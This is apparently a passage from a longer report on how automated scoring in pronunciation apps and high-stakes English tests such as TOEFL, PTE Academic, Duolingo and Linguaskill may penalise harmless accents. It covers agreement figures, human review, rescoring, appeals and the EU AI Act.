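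None of the 42 apps measured intelligibility, and the most common score was for accentedness. Fewer than 5% used colour or larger letters to show which syllables to stress. About a quarter offered listening practice with several speakers, even though Yao and colleagues' results suggest that listening practice is especially effective. Nearly all of the apps will therefore coach a learner towards an accent, even if the learner's goal is to be understood.

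Teachers can make up for some of this by choosing what learners practise. Silpachai and colleagues recommend testing learners first, training them only on sounds they have trouble with, and covering fewer pairs of sounds over several sessions. A teacher could narrow the list further by leaving out sounds that rarely cause misunderstandings. In *Oral Proficiency Training in Dutch L2*, Cucchiarini, Neri and Strik describe a system that takes a similar approach, giving automatic feedback on a chosen set of problem sounds. This feedback can help learners even if it is occasionally wrong.

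Practising in pairs is another easy improvement. Ngo and colleagues found a larger average effect for learners who practised with a peer than for those who practised alone, and they suggest that partners help each other interpret the feedback. A partner can also object when the software rejects a word that was clear. Issa and Hahn-Powell propose alternating software sessions with class discussions, and having students use what they learned from the software to comment on each other's pronunciation. The teacher can then spend limited listening time on the software's judgements that learners dispute or don't understand.

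To find out whether a term of practice has worked, a teacher could record learners reading sentences they have never practised, at the start and end of term, and have another class write down what they hear. Mixing up the two sets of recordings would stop the listeners from knowing which came later, and each listener should hear each sentence only once. The app's own score can't replace this check, since it may rise just because learners have got used to the app's sentences.

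## Automated scoring in high-stakes English tests

Universities, employers and immigration offices rely on English tests that software scores wholly or partly, and these tests treat pronunciation differently. They include ETS's TOEFL iBT, Pearson's PTE Academic, the Duolingo English Test and Cambridge English's Linguaskill. ETS relaunched the TOEFL iBT with new tasks in January 2026. Linguaskill is mainly for course placement and recruitment.

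### What each test treats as good pronunciation

In the new TOEFL speaking section, test takers repeat sentences and answer a prerecorded interviewer. *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li et al., 2025) lists intelligibility among the qualities that the scorer assesses in both tasks, and its examples of what intelligibility measures are the correctness of pronunciation and the naturalness of rhythm and prosody. A scorer can rate a sound as correct or a rhythm as natural only by comparing it with some reference, so these measures seem closer to accentedness than to how much listeners understand.

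ETS's published criteria for test takers are about being understood. Full marks in the interview require pronunciation that is "easily intelligible", with rhythm and intonation that convey meaning. A speaker can get 4 out of 5 even if listeners need a little effort for the occasional word. Neither task's criteria mention accent. The French speaker who says "ze" and gives every syllable the same weight, but is understood by everybody, could therefore get full marks from a rater and a low value on the scorer's measures.

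Training may correct some of this. ETS trains the scorer to predict human ratings, so if raters ignore harmless accents, the scorer should learn to give little weight to the sounds involved. But speakers with natural rhythm tend to have good grammar and a large vocabulary, so the scorer can predict ratings better by rewarding rhythm, even if the raters ignored it.

Pearson explicitly includes accent in its scale, which runs from 0 to 5. The *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* labels a score of 1 "Intrusive" and describes a strong foreign accent that makes about a third of the words hard for listeners to understand. At 2, listeners "might need to adjust to the accent". To score 5, a speaker must produce every vowel and consonant in a way listeners easily understand, stress every word correctly, and run sounds together as in continuous speech.

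This scale works well for speakers who become harder to understand as their accents get stronger. It is harder to apply to the French speaker. Listeners understand every word, which fits a 4 or 5, but the speaker always mispronounces "th" and has unclear stress, which fits a 2 or 3. The score then depends on how raters scored similar speakers in the training recordings.

The *Duolingo English Test Technical Manual* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025) includes intelligibility and comprehensibility under pronunciation, along with individual sounds, stress, rhythm and intonation. Its example of an automated measure is the acoustic model's confidence in its transcription. This confidence is an indirect measure of intelligibility, and it also depends on which accents the model was trained on.

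The public score descriptions are fairly lenient towards accents. According to Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026), speakers in the top band, 155 to 160, have pronunciation that is "clear and natural throughout". Speakers in the next band, 130 to 150, may make occasional mistakes as long as they are not hard to follow. Duolingo equates that band with C1, so the French speaker's pronunciation would fit a high score.

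Linguaskill has a separate part for reading aloud, which is marked entirely on pronunciation, including overall intelligibility, individual sounds, stress, rhythm and intonation (Xu, Brenchley and colleagues, 2020, *Building a validity argument for the Speaking test*). In the other four parts, pronunciation shares a criterion with fluency.

### How much pronunciation counts, and who scores it

The companies' documents allow only rough estimates of pronunciation's weight:

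| Test | Weight of pronunciation | Who scores it |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL iBT | Part of intelligibility, which is one of three qualities in the repetition task and one of four in the interview | Software and people |
| PTE Academic | 5 of the 13 points for repeating a sentence and 5 of the 16 for describing an image | Software, except for unusual recordings |
| Duolingo English Test | One of six speaking criteria | Software |
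| Linguaskill (2020 version) | All of the reading-aloud part, which is 20% of the mark, and some of the rest | Software, with examiners for uncertain cases |

If the criteria carry equal weight within each part of Linguaskill, pronunciation and fluency together make up half of the speaking mark. Based on the PTE points, pronunciation seems to be worth about a third of the marks for those two tasks, but Pearson also adjusts for question difficulty, so its share of the final score may differ.

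Pronunciation can affect a PTE listening score. Pearson scores two tasks, repeating sentences and retelling a lecture, partly on pronunciation and counts their points towards listening as well as speaking. Together they make up 30% of the listening score, according to the weights in Pearson's *Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*. An applicant who understands a lecture perfectly could therefore get a lower listening score because of a strong accent.

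People have become more involved in scoring PTE Academic. Suzuki, who was Pearson's director of test development, described it in 2018 as fully automatically scored. In July 2025, Pearson announced two new speaking tasks and a scoring model with a larger role for human experts, according to Pearson's *How PTE Academic supports its test outcomes*. These experts review what test takers say in tasks such as describing an image, but software alone scores pronunciation and fluency unless a recording is too quiet or unclear for the software to score reliably.

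ETS scores answers with software, but people score those for which the software has low confidence and check a random sample of the rest. Manna and colleagues also state that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses, but they do not explain how ETS combines these ratings with the automated scores. This makes it hard to tell how often a human rater would change a pronunciation penalty.

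The companies also respond differently when their software has difficulty recognising speech. In the Linguaskill system that Xu and colleagues describe, low recogniser confidence was one reason for sending an answer to an examiner. In Duolingo's system, low confidence counts as evidence of poor intelligibility and can lower the score. Under Linguaskill's approach, an examiner may therefore hear the answer if the recogniser has difficulty with an accent that people understand easily.

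Linguaskill may no longer depend on this safeguard. Cambridge English's *Quality assurance for Linguaskill Speaking and Writing* describes examiners marking the extended responses. The 2020 agreement figures are therefore evidence about the automated scorer and may not describe how Cambridge English marks the test today.

### The published agreement figures

The companies report agreement between software and people in different ways:

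| Test and year of the figures | What was compared | Software and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL iBT, 2025 | Speaking | Correlation of .89 | Correlation of .96 |
| PTE Academic, 2018 | Speaking overall | Correlation of .96 | Not given |
| Duolingo English Test, 2025 | Speaking tasks | Correlation of .84 | Correlation of .85 |
| Linguaskill, 2020 | CEFR level for speaking | Same level for 56.8%, within one level for 96.6% | Single-examiner reliability of .90 |

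The raters account for most of the difference between Duolingo's scorer, which seems to match people almost perfectly, and ETS's, which falls well short. ETS compared its scorer with the average of two ratings. If two raters correlate at .96 and their errors are random, their average has a reliability of 2 × .96 ÷ 1.96 = .98, and a perfect scorer would correlate with it at √.98 = .99. ETS's scorer reached .89, which is 90% of that maximum.

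Duolingo's raters agreed with each other less, so the highest correlation a scorer could reach with their ratings is lower. Naismith and colleagues averaged one or two ratings for each test session, which puts that maximum between .92 and .96. Their scorer's correlation of .84 is 88% to 91% of the maximum. The two scorers are therefore about equally good at predicting ratings free of random error, although differences between the samples could affect the comparison.

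In its guide for teachers, Duolingo wrongly presents a correlation of .85 as meaning that the software agrees with people "about 85% of the time". If scores are jointly normal and each level is one standard deviation wide, two sets of scores with this correlation would place a speaker at the same level only about 58% of the time, which is close to the Linguaskill result.

Linguaskill's 96.6% is less impressive than it looks because most test takers were in the middle of the scale. Examiners had placed 13% of the 9,286 at A2, 36% at B1 and 35% at B2, so a program that gave everyone B1 would have been within one level for 84% of them. The scorer clearly did better than that, but it tended to score strong speakers too low and weak ones too high. Uncertain predictions tend to fall near the average, which would hurt applicants who need a high score.

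Xu and colleagues report much higher agreement, 95.6% on the exact level, when examiners marked the answers that the software might have got wrong. A large proportion of answers went to examiners, so this result is for the combined system and is weak evidence of how well the software scores alone.

### What a whole-test figure can hide

Pearson's headline figure is the correlation of .96 for speaking. Pearson reports it alongside a count of more than 400,000 spoken responses scored by both people and software. But Suzuki (2018), in *Automated Scoring of English Language Skills to Achieve High Reliability, High Efficiency*, also gave results for separate skills, from a sample of 158:

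| What was scored | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Speaking overall | .96 |
| Accuracy | .95 |
| Content | .92 |
| Vocabulary | .90 |
| Fluency | .82 |
| Pronunciation | .81 |

The software's scores account for 92% of the variance in human ratings of speaking overall (.96²) and 66% of the variance in pronunciation ratings. Pearson may have improved the scorer since 2018, but readers could not tell from the overall figure whether pronunciation scoring had improved.

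An overall score can even agree with raters almost perfectly if the scorer ignores pronunciation. Suppose raters average six criteria that each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate with one another at .8. A scorer reproduces five of them exactly and leaves out pronunciation. The sum of six criteria has a variance of 6 + 30 × .8 = 30, and the sum of five has a variance of 5 + 20 × .8 = 21. Their covariance is 21 + 5 × .8 = 25, so:

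correlation = 25 ÷ √(30 × 21) = .996

The scorer does so well because people with good grammar and vocabulary usually have good pronunciation too. Naismith and colleagues argue that Duolingo's scorer gives the criteria the same weights as human raters do, because its scores correlate with the raters' scores about as well as the raters' scores correlate with each other. This calculation suggests that similar correlations don't show that the weights are the same, since two scorers can weight pronunciation very differently and still produce nearly the same ranking.

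The weight given to pronunciation still matters to individual test takers. If a scorer takes one standard deviation off a speaker's pronunciation score because of a harmless accent, the average of the six criteria falls by 0.18 of its own standard deviation. That would lower the speaking score by about 4 points on Duolingo's scale of 10 to 160.

Random error probably doesn't explain all of Pearson's lower figure for pronunciation. PTE Academic had 35 speaking questions in 2018. If Pearson averaged each person's pronunciation scores over most of them, random errors should largely have cancelled out, leaving consistent differences between the software's scores and the raters' scores for particular speakers. Accent is one plausible cause, but confirming it would require separate results for each L1.

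### Who decides what score is enough

Test companies report scores, and the organisations that use them set the minimum scores they require. Pearson's guide gives typical PTE minimums of 51 to 60 for undergraduate degrees and 57 to 67 for postgraduate degrees. Some universities look only at the overall score, while others also set a minimum for speaking. Professional bodies can set their own minimums for registration, and governments set minimums for visas. Pearson shares results with the immigration authorities in Australia and New Zealand if test takers choose this when booking, and automatically sends results of the UK visa version to the British government.

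A university that requires a PTE score of 65 in every skill is asking for much better reading than speaking, perhaps without knowing it. In July 2025, Pearson updated its comparison of PTE with IELTS, whose speaking test is an interview with a human examiner. A PTE score of 65 now corresponds to an IELTS score of 7.5 for reading and listening, 6.5 for writing and 6.0 for speaking.

Measurement error matters most near the cut score. Naismith and colleagues report a standard error of 5.68 points for Duolingo's speaking score. Suppose a university requires 100, and an applicant would average 105 over many attempts. If the errors are normally distributed, the applicant has about a 19% chance of falling short on one attempt. If the scoring also took off 4 points for the applicant's accent, the chance would rise to 43%.

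The standard error doesn't include an accent penalty. Duolingo estimated the error from people who took the test twice within a week, and a scorer that marks down the same accent both times looks consistent. The test's high reliability for speaking (.94) is therefore good evidence against large random errors, but not against accent bias.

Duolingo also sends universities a recording of up to three minutes of the applicant speaking. An admissions officer who notices a surprisingly low speaking score can listen to it. This could reveal a serious scoring error, although the officer may also be unfamiliar with the accent.

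Applicants who suspect that one test penalises their accent can often take another, but they may have less choice in Britain. In 2025 the Home Office was consulting companies about its own English test, intended to replace the commercial tests it approves for visas. With a single test, applicants would find any accent bias in the scoring much harder to avoid.

### A native speaker who fell short

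In August 2017, news outlets reported that Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet with two university degrees, had scored 74 on PTE Academic while seeking permanent residence in Australia, below the 79 the government required. Kennedy's first language is English. Pearson denied any fault in its test or scoring software, and said that the immigration department had set a very high bar for permanent residence.

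The reports said that Kennedy had fallen short on oral fluency, although the case is often described as software failing to recognise Irish-accented speech. PTE Academic scores oral fluency, which covers hesitations, pauses and smooth phrasing, separately from pronunciation. The visa requirement applied to the overall speaking score, which combined fluency, pronunciation and the content of the answers. The published facts therefore do not establish that pronunciation was responsible for the result.

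Accent could still have played a part through fluency. A year later, Suzuki described the fluency model as comparing the lengths of a speaker's sounds and pauses with those of native speakers. If most of those native speakers came from outside Ireland, Irish timing might have looked slightly unusual. But a speaker with any accent could also lose fluency points by pausing to choose words.

If Kennedy should have scored 90, the maximum, bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. Suzuki gives a reliability of .91 for PTE speaking. If scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would be 15 × √(1 − .91) = 4.5 points. Someone who would average 79 would then have about a 13% chance of scoring 74 or less, but someone who would average 90 would have less than one chance in a thousand. Unfamiliar tasks, a poor recording or a way of speaking that the scorer marked down seem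 more likely causes.

One case proves that a highly educated native speaker can miss the cut score. It does not show how often this happens, because native speakers who pass are not reported in the news. Pearson could estimate this rate by testing several hundred native speakers with a range of accents. If none of 300 fell below the cut score, the true failure rate would probably be under 1%. That result would still not show whether the test is fair to L2 speakers, who make up most of the people it affects.

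Pearson was right that the government chose the cut score. In the company's current comparison, a speaking score of 79 corresponds to 7.0 on IELTS, and 88 to 8.0. But a high cut score doesn't fully answer the complaint. Someone who has spoken English all their life, studied in it and worked in it should be able to reach even a high score, unless the test also measures something other than English ability.

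### Speed, cost and consistency

Automated scoring greatly helps applicants with a deadline. Duolingo delivers results within two days, Pearson typically within 48 hours and ETS within 72. The Duolingo test takes about an hour and is available online at any time, so someone who lives far from a test centre doesn't have to travel.

Lower prices can allow people to apply who could not otherwise afford to. In market research in 2020 and 2021 with 7,200 test takers and nearly 250 score users from American, Canadian and British institutions, ETS found demand for an affordable, easily accessible test. Automated scoring can help keep prices down because a company doesn't have to pay an examiner for every extra answer. Testing at home also saves money, so it is unclear how much of a low price is due to the scoring.

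Many people are comfortable talking to a computer. Xu and colleagues describe a survey of 3,601 learners in 23 countries who tried the Linguaskill speaking test. About 70% agreed that the test let them show their ability, but 19.3% preferred to speak to a person. Linguaskill does not directly test how well someone can keep a conversation going.

Automated scoring applies the same model to every answer, so an examiner's tiredness or irritability can't affect the score. Pearson's *PTE Academic scoring* presents the absence of a human examiner as a way to reduce bias, which is fair with respect to an individual examiner's mood. Suzuki's description of automated scoring as "bias-free" goes too far, because the software learns from human ratings and can reproduce prejudices that the raters share.

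Broad training data reduces the risk of penalising accents. Pearson collected answers from more than 10,000 people with 126 first languages when it developed PTE Academic. That averages only about 80 people per language, and some languages must have had far fewer. The scorer could therefore be accurate for Mandarin speakers but poor for speakers of a language with only a few recordings.

Consistency also means that a scorer biased against an accent affects everyone who has it, whereas a harsh examiner affects only the people they assess. Automation benefits all test takers, but the harm from accent bias falls on a few groups. Faster results are poor compensation for an applicant who loses a university place because of an accent that lecturers would have understood. Companies could keep most of the speed by having people listen to speakers who are near a cut score or have accents that the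 software handles badly.

### Coaching aimed at the scorer

Coaching can make a score less accurate even if the software stays the same. The software relies on measurable features that usually go with good English, such as few pauses and sounds close to the reference pronunciation. These features become weaker evidence of ability if coaches train people to produce them without improving their English.

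For example, a test-taker who has memorised a general description that fits most pictures can deliver it quickly and without hesitation. They are fluent in that description, but may not be as fluent in a seminar or on a hospital ward.

Test companies try to stop candidates from scoring well with memorised or generic answers. Pearson gives no points if an answer doesn't deal properly with the question because it relies on prepared material. Duolingo gives very low scores to answers that are off topic or highly repetitive. Pearson's *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* argues for combining automated systems with human judgement. Human reviewers can notice when an answer is technically on topic but would fit almost any picture.

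Reviewing the content doesn't address accent coaching. A candidate may spend weeks changing a harmless pronunciation of "th" or copying American rhythm because the scorer rewards it, without becoming any easier for lecturers to understand. Their higher score then means that they sound closer to the reference pronunciation. This is a sensible choice because the score matters to them, but they could have spent the time on vocabulary or listening.

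Coaching is also unfair to people who can't afford it. If two applicants have equally good English and would each average exactly a university's cut score for speaking on the Duolingo test, each has a 50% chance of passing. If one pays for coaching that adds 5 points without improving their English, their chance rises to 81%.

Not all coaching has this effect. A teacher who helps a learner distinguish "collect" from "correct" may raise the score and prevent misunderstandings. Familiarity with the tasks can make a score more accurate, because a good speaker no longer loses points for being confused about what to do.

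To check whether coaching raises pronunciation scores more than intelligibility, test companies could recruit coached and uncoached people with the same score and have listeners transcribe new speech from both groups. If listeners understand the coached group less well, coaching has raised scores more than intelligibility. The companies would need to repeat the study periodically because coaches adapt to each new version of a test. Agreement figures from before a coaching method spread may also no longer hold.

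## Human review, appeals and legal duties

A second judgement can correct a wrong pronunciation score if something triggers it and the second judge doesn't make the same mistake. Companies can have people listen to some or all of the answers before they release a score. Otherwise it is up to the test taker to complain, pay for a rescore or take the test again.

### Two scores for every answer

In the most thorough arrangement, a human rater and the software both score every answer. The testing company combines the two scores and calls in another rater if they differ too much. Every TOEFL response used to get both a human and an automated score, according to TOEFL Resources, an independent website about the test. The site quotes a newer ETS document in which AI "manages most of the scoring" and people review a sample.

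Averaging two scores works well against random errors. If the errors are independent and equally large, the typical error shrinks by 29%. But if only the software penalises an accent, averaging just halves the penalty, unless the gap is big enough to bring in another rater. Suppose a French speaker deserves 4 out of 5, and the company calls in another rater when the scores differ by more than one point:

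| Software | Rater | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 | Another rater listens |
| 3.2 | 4 | The speaker gets the average, 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | The speaker gets 3 |

The last row is the worst case for the speaker. The software and the rater both deduct a point for the accent, and their agreement makes the score look more trustworthy. Cambridge Assessment's *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Human* argues that an exam is better when it combines two different judgements. That is true if the judgements are different, but a scorer trained on human ratings has learned any prejudice that the raters share.

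Having people score every answer also gives up most of the savings. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, Williamson (2026) describes how hard it is to add human review without losing the efficiency of automation. Most companies therefore have to choose which answers people will listen to.

### Review when the software is unsure

One way to choose which answers a person should review is to estimate how reliable the software's marks are. Cambridge English's *A guide to hybrid marking of Writing* describes this method for the digital versions of several of its exams, including B2 First. The software marks each answer, and a second model estimates how far to trust the mark. If the mark is doubtful, or the answer is unusual in a way that might involve cheating, an examiner marks it. Examiners also mark a random selection so that the company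 can monitor the software. The candidate receives either the software's mark or an examiner's.

IELTS's *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity* recommends a similar arrangement for language tests in general, and adds that heavily accented speech is harder for software to analyse. IELTS has a commercial reason to stress the limits of automation, since human examiners conduct its speaking test. Still, the advice makes sense for an accent that the software has rarely processed, because a person listens when the software's confidence drops.

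Problems arise when the software is confident but wrong. Suppose the training data contained hundreds of French speakers, and the raters had consistently taken a point off for their accent. The scorer could then predict the deduction very reliably. Its confidence would be high, because it estimates how closely the scores will match the raters'. Williamson warns more generally that the confidence measures of current AI systems do not necessarily reflect their accuracy.

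In a hypothetical test with 1,000 answers, 60 get wrong scores because of bad audio and 40 because of a learned accent penalty. The company sends the 200 answers with the least certain scores to human raters, including 45 of the 60 with bad audio. If the accent doesn't affect confidence, the 40 penalised answers are no more likely to be sent than other answers with good audio, so the raters will hear only about 7 of them. Some of those raters may then confirm the penalty.

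Random checks can catch errors that the software makes with high confidence, but a 5% sample would include only two of those 40 speakers. The sample is mainly useful for revealing patterns. If raters regularly give speakers of one language higher scores than the software does, the company can investigate and rescore the whole group. For languages with fewer test-takers, a flat 5% sample is too small to show this. If 400 speakers of a language took the test each year, raters would hear 20 of them, and the margin of error on the average gap would be about ±0.25 standard deviations. It would help to check a larger share of small groups and to have raters write down what they hear before they rate it. Raters should finish both the notes and the rating before they see the software's score, which might influence them.

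### Review near the cut score

A company or university can also review everyone who narrowly fails, so that reviewers spend their time where a small error changes the outcome. This works well for random error, but less well for accent penalties, because a large penalty can push a speaker's score below the range that people check.

Take again the applicant who would average 105 for speaking on the Duolingo test with fair scoring, and needs 100. Suppose that somebody reviews all scores less than five points below the requirement. With the same standard error as before, the results are:

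| Points lost for accent | Chance of falling short | Share of those failures that get a review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 79% |
| 4 | 43% | 66% |
| 10 | 81% | 38% |

Widening the range of scores reviewed would help an applicant who loses 10 points, but it would add to the reviewers' work. Reviewers should also check scores just above the cut, or they will correct false alarms but not missed errors.

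A test company cannot easily single out borderline scores for review, because it sells one score to thousands of institutions with different requirements, and nearly every score is close to at least one institution's cutoff. A university knows its own requirement and is better placed to ask for a review, but it usually cannot change the score. It would have to accept other evidence, such as an interview, or arrange for the test company to rescore borderline applicants.

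### Rescoring on request

Pearson and ETS both let test takers pay to have a speaking score reviewed. The PTE conditions below come from Pearson's *Requesting a PTE Rescore or Technical Review*, last updated in August 2025. The TOEFL deadline and restriction come from ETS's *Understand scores*, and the fee comes from *3 Reasons to Request a TOEFL Rescore (and 4 Not To)* by the test-preparation company PrepScholar.

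| | PTE Academic | TOEFL iBT speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $160 | $80 |
| Deadline | 14 days after the score appears | 30 days after the test |
| Ruled out if the test taker has | Booked another test, or already requested a rescore of this one | Asked ETS to send the scores to an institution |

These restrictions are awkward for candidates with deadlines. A TOEFL candidate who sends the scores to a university straight away loses the right to a review, and a PTE candidate who books another test as a precaution can no longer get the first one rescored.

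The value of a rescore depends on who or what does it. According to PrepScholar, new raters re-evaluate TOEFL answers, and their score replaces the original even if it is lower. Human raters can overturn a penalty that came only from the software. Software normally scores PTE pronunciation alone, so a rescore helps a speaker with an unfamiliar accent only if a person or a different model does it. Williamson notes that a neural network trained on human marks always gives the same answer the same mark, so running it again would repeat the penalty. A scorer based on a large language model may give a different mark the second time, but only by chance.

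Pearson offers a separate technical review for suspected recording problems. It costs $50 and comes with a free new test if Pearson finds a fault, according to Arno's *PTE Rescore/Review*, a guide from another test-preparation company. This is the right remedy for a broken microphone, but it doesn't help a speaker whose clear recording got a low score because of an accent.

Test takers who disagree with the outcome of a PTE rescore can appeal within 15 business days for another $120, which brings the total cost to $280. But Pearson's *PTE Appeals Policy* limits appeals to whether the company followed its procedures, and rules out any reassessment of the test. An appeal could therefore fail even if the software had marked the test taker down for their accent, as long as Pearson had followed its procedures.

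Arno notes that Pearson doesn't publish how often its rescores change a result, and assumes that the rate is very low. Even a published rate would be hard to interpret. A low one could mean that the original scores were right, or that the rescoring repeats the original mistakes. People who pay $160 for a rescore are also probably more confident of their English, or richer, than others who failed. Rates for each first language, along with rescores of a random sample at Pearson's expense, would be much more informative.

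### Free retakes

Random errors that lower an applicant's score on one test may raise it on a retake. If the Duolingo applicant is scored fairly, a second independent attempt cuts the chance of falling short from 19% to about 4%. For an applicant who loses 4 points because of an accent, a second attempt cuts it from 43% to 19%, the same risk that a fairly scored applicant faces with one attempt.

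Retakes also let in more people who don't meet the requirement. Someone who would average 95 passes 19% of the time on one attempt and 34% of the time with two. A university may consider this reasonable if it means turning away fewer capable applicants, but it should be aware of the trade-off. Offering the retake free at least stops the second chance from depending on the applicant's money. The retake would be more useful if a person, rather than the same software, scored it.

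### Professional standards

The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly publish the main standards for testing in the United States. *Test Fairness in Second Language Assessment* (2016) summarises the definition of fairness in the 2014 edition. Under that definition, test takers should be treated equitably during testing and have equitable access to what the test measures. Scores should be free of measurement bias, and good evidence should support interpreting them as the test owner intends.

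Automated scoring does well on equitable treatment because every speaker is scored by the same software. It can still fail on measurement bias if the software deducts points for an accent that listeners understand. A company that defends its test by saying it scores everyone the same way has addressed only part of the standard.

Naismith and colleagues report that outside evaluators have assessed the Duolingo test's processes and documentation against these standards, and that Duolingo continually evaluates them against its own responsible AI standards. Companies aren't obliged to invite this much scrutiny. But a favourable evaluation of a whole testing programme doesn't establish that its pronunciation scores are fair to a particular group, such as Vietnamese speakers. Readers need the results for that group to judge whether its scores are fair.

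The code of ethics of the International Language Testing Association, the field's professional body, prohibits members from discriminating against test takers because of their language background. Marking down a harmless accent is arguably discrimination of this kind. However, the code and the American standards are professional commitments rather than laws, so they give a test taker grounds for a complaint but not usually a right to a new score.

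Ofqual, the qualifications regulator for England, does not allow AI alone to decide a student's mark in the qualifications it regulates, which include the main school exams, GCSEs and A levels. Its reasons include the requirement for human judgement and the risks of bias and inaccuracy. IELTS cites this rule in support of hybrid marking, but the rule applies to a language test only if Ofqual regulates that test as a qualification.

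Williamson leaves open how much human involvement is enough. People could re-mark every answer, re-mark some, or only monitor the statistics. These options offer very different protection. Monitoring may detect that a language group's average has dropped since last year, but it won't find an accent penalty that has been there from the start. Williamson also points out that reducing human marking can erode expertise, which would leave fewer people able to recognise a wrong score.

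### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. High-risk uses include deciding access or admission to educational institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and selecting job applicants.

The classification depends mainly on what a system is for, so a privately owned language test isn't exempt. A scorer sold to universities for admissions probably falls within the Act. The company's case for saying that it only supplies a number and the university decides seems weak when the university automatically rejects everyone below a cut score, and the score arguably evaluates a learning outcome anyway. Practice apps are a less clear case, especially if people use them on their own rather than through a school. The Act can also apply to companies based outside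 the EU if the output of their systems is used there, so an American test would not be exempt merely because it scores answers in the United States.

Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. These people must be able to disregard or override its output, and the Act specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. An explanation could help an applicant discover that pronunciation caused a low score, but the Act doesn't guarantee that a person will rescore the answer.

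Under the 2024 text, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. Anyone relying on the Act in a dispute over a score should first check the amended dates.

Galaczi and Pastorino-Campos (2025) argue in *Ethical AI for language assessment* that the use of AI in high-stakes language tests should face ethical and regulatory scrutiny. Both work for Cambridge, which sells such tests. Their colleagues Morley and Walland (2025) observe in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking* that research on marking with language models has focused more on accuracy than on bias and explainability. Regulators who ask for evidence on bias may therefore find little so far.

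### Who answers for the score

Muñoz Sánchez's University of Gothenburg dissertation, *Fairness in the Age of Automation* (2026), supports a cautious approach, although it is about writing. It covers systems that assign CEFR levels to learners' essays, mostly in Swedish but also in English and French. Two of its five articles tested whether names in an essay bias the result by suggesting an ethnicity or gender. Overall, the systems seemed to rely on relevant features of the learners' language, but they performed far below the level acceptable for high-stakes use.

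So a system can base its scores on the right features and still be too inaccurate for decisions that affect people's futures. The finding that it uses the right features doesn't carry over easily to pronunciation. An accent is part of the sounds that a pronunciation scorer has to judge, unlike a name in an essay, which a developer can replace without changing the grammar. The University of Gothenburg's announcement, *Is the use of AI for Language Assessments Reliable Enough?*, refers to shortcomings in automated language assessment generally, which a study of essays can't establish.

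Test companies also say they want people to remain responsible. *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital* (Martin, 2026) reports that speakers at an admissions summit held by Pearson in November 2026 advised universities to question a test owner's reasons for using AI, look for transparency about its role and make sure that people answer for the decisions. Sarah Hughes, Pearson's director of assessment, research and validity, said that a test should use AI only where it strengthens the test. Pearson has an interest here because it sells PTE Academic to the universities it was advising.

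The advice is sound, but accountability does little to help an applicant unless the accountable person can do something about the score. An admissions officer can't correct a PTE result, and a Pearson employee who handles an appeal can't reassess the test. If an applicant loses a place because of their accent, both can truthfully say they followed the rules. A university could avoid this by naming someone with the authority to listen to a recording, interview the applicant and waive the speaking requirement.
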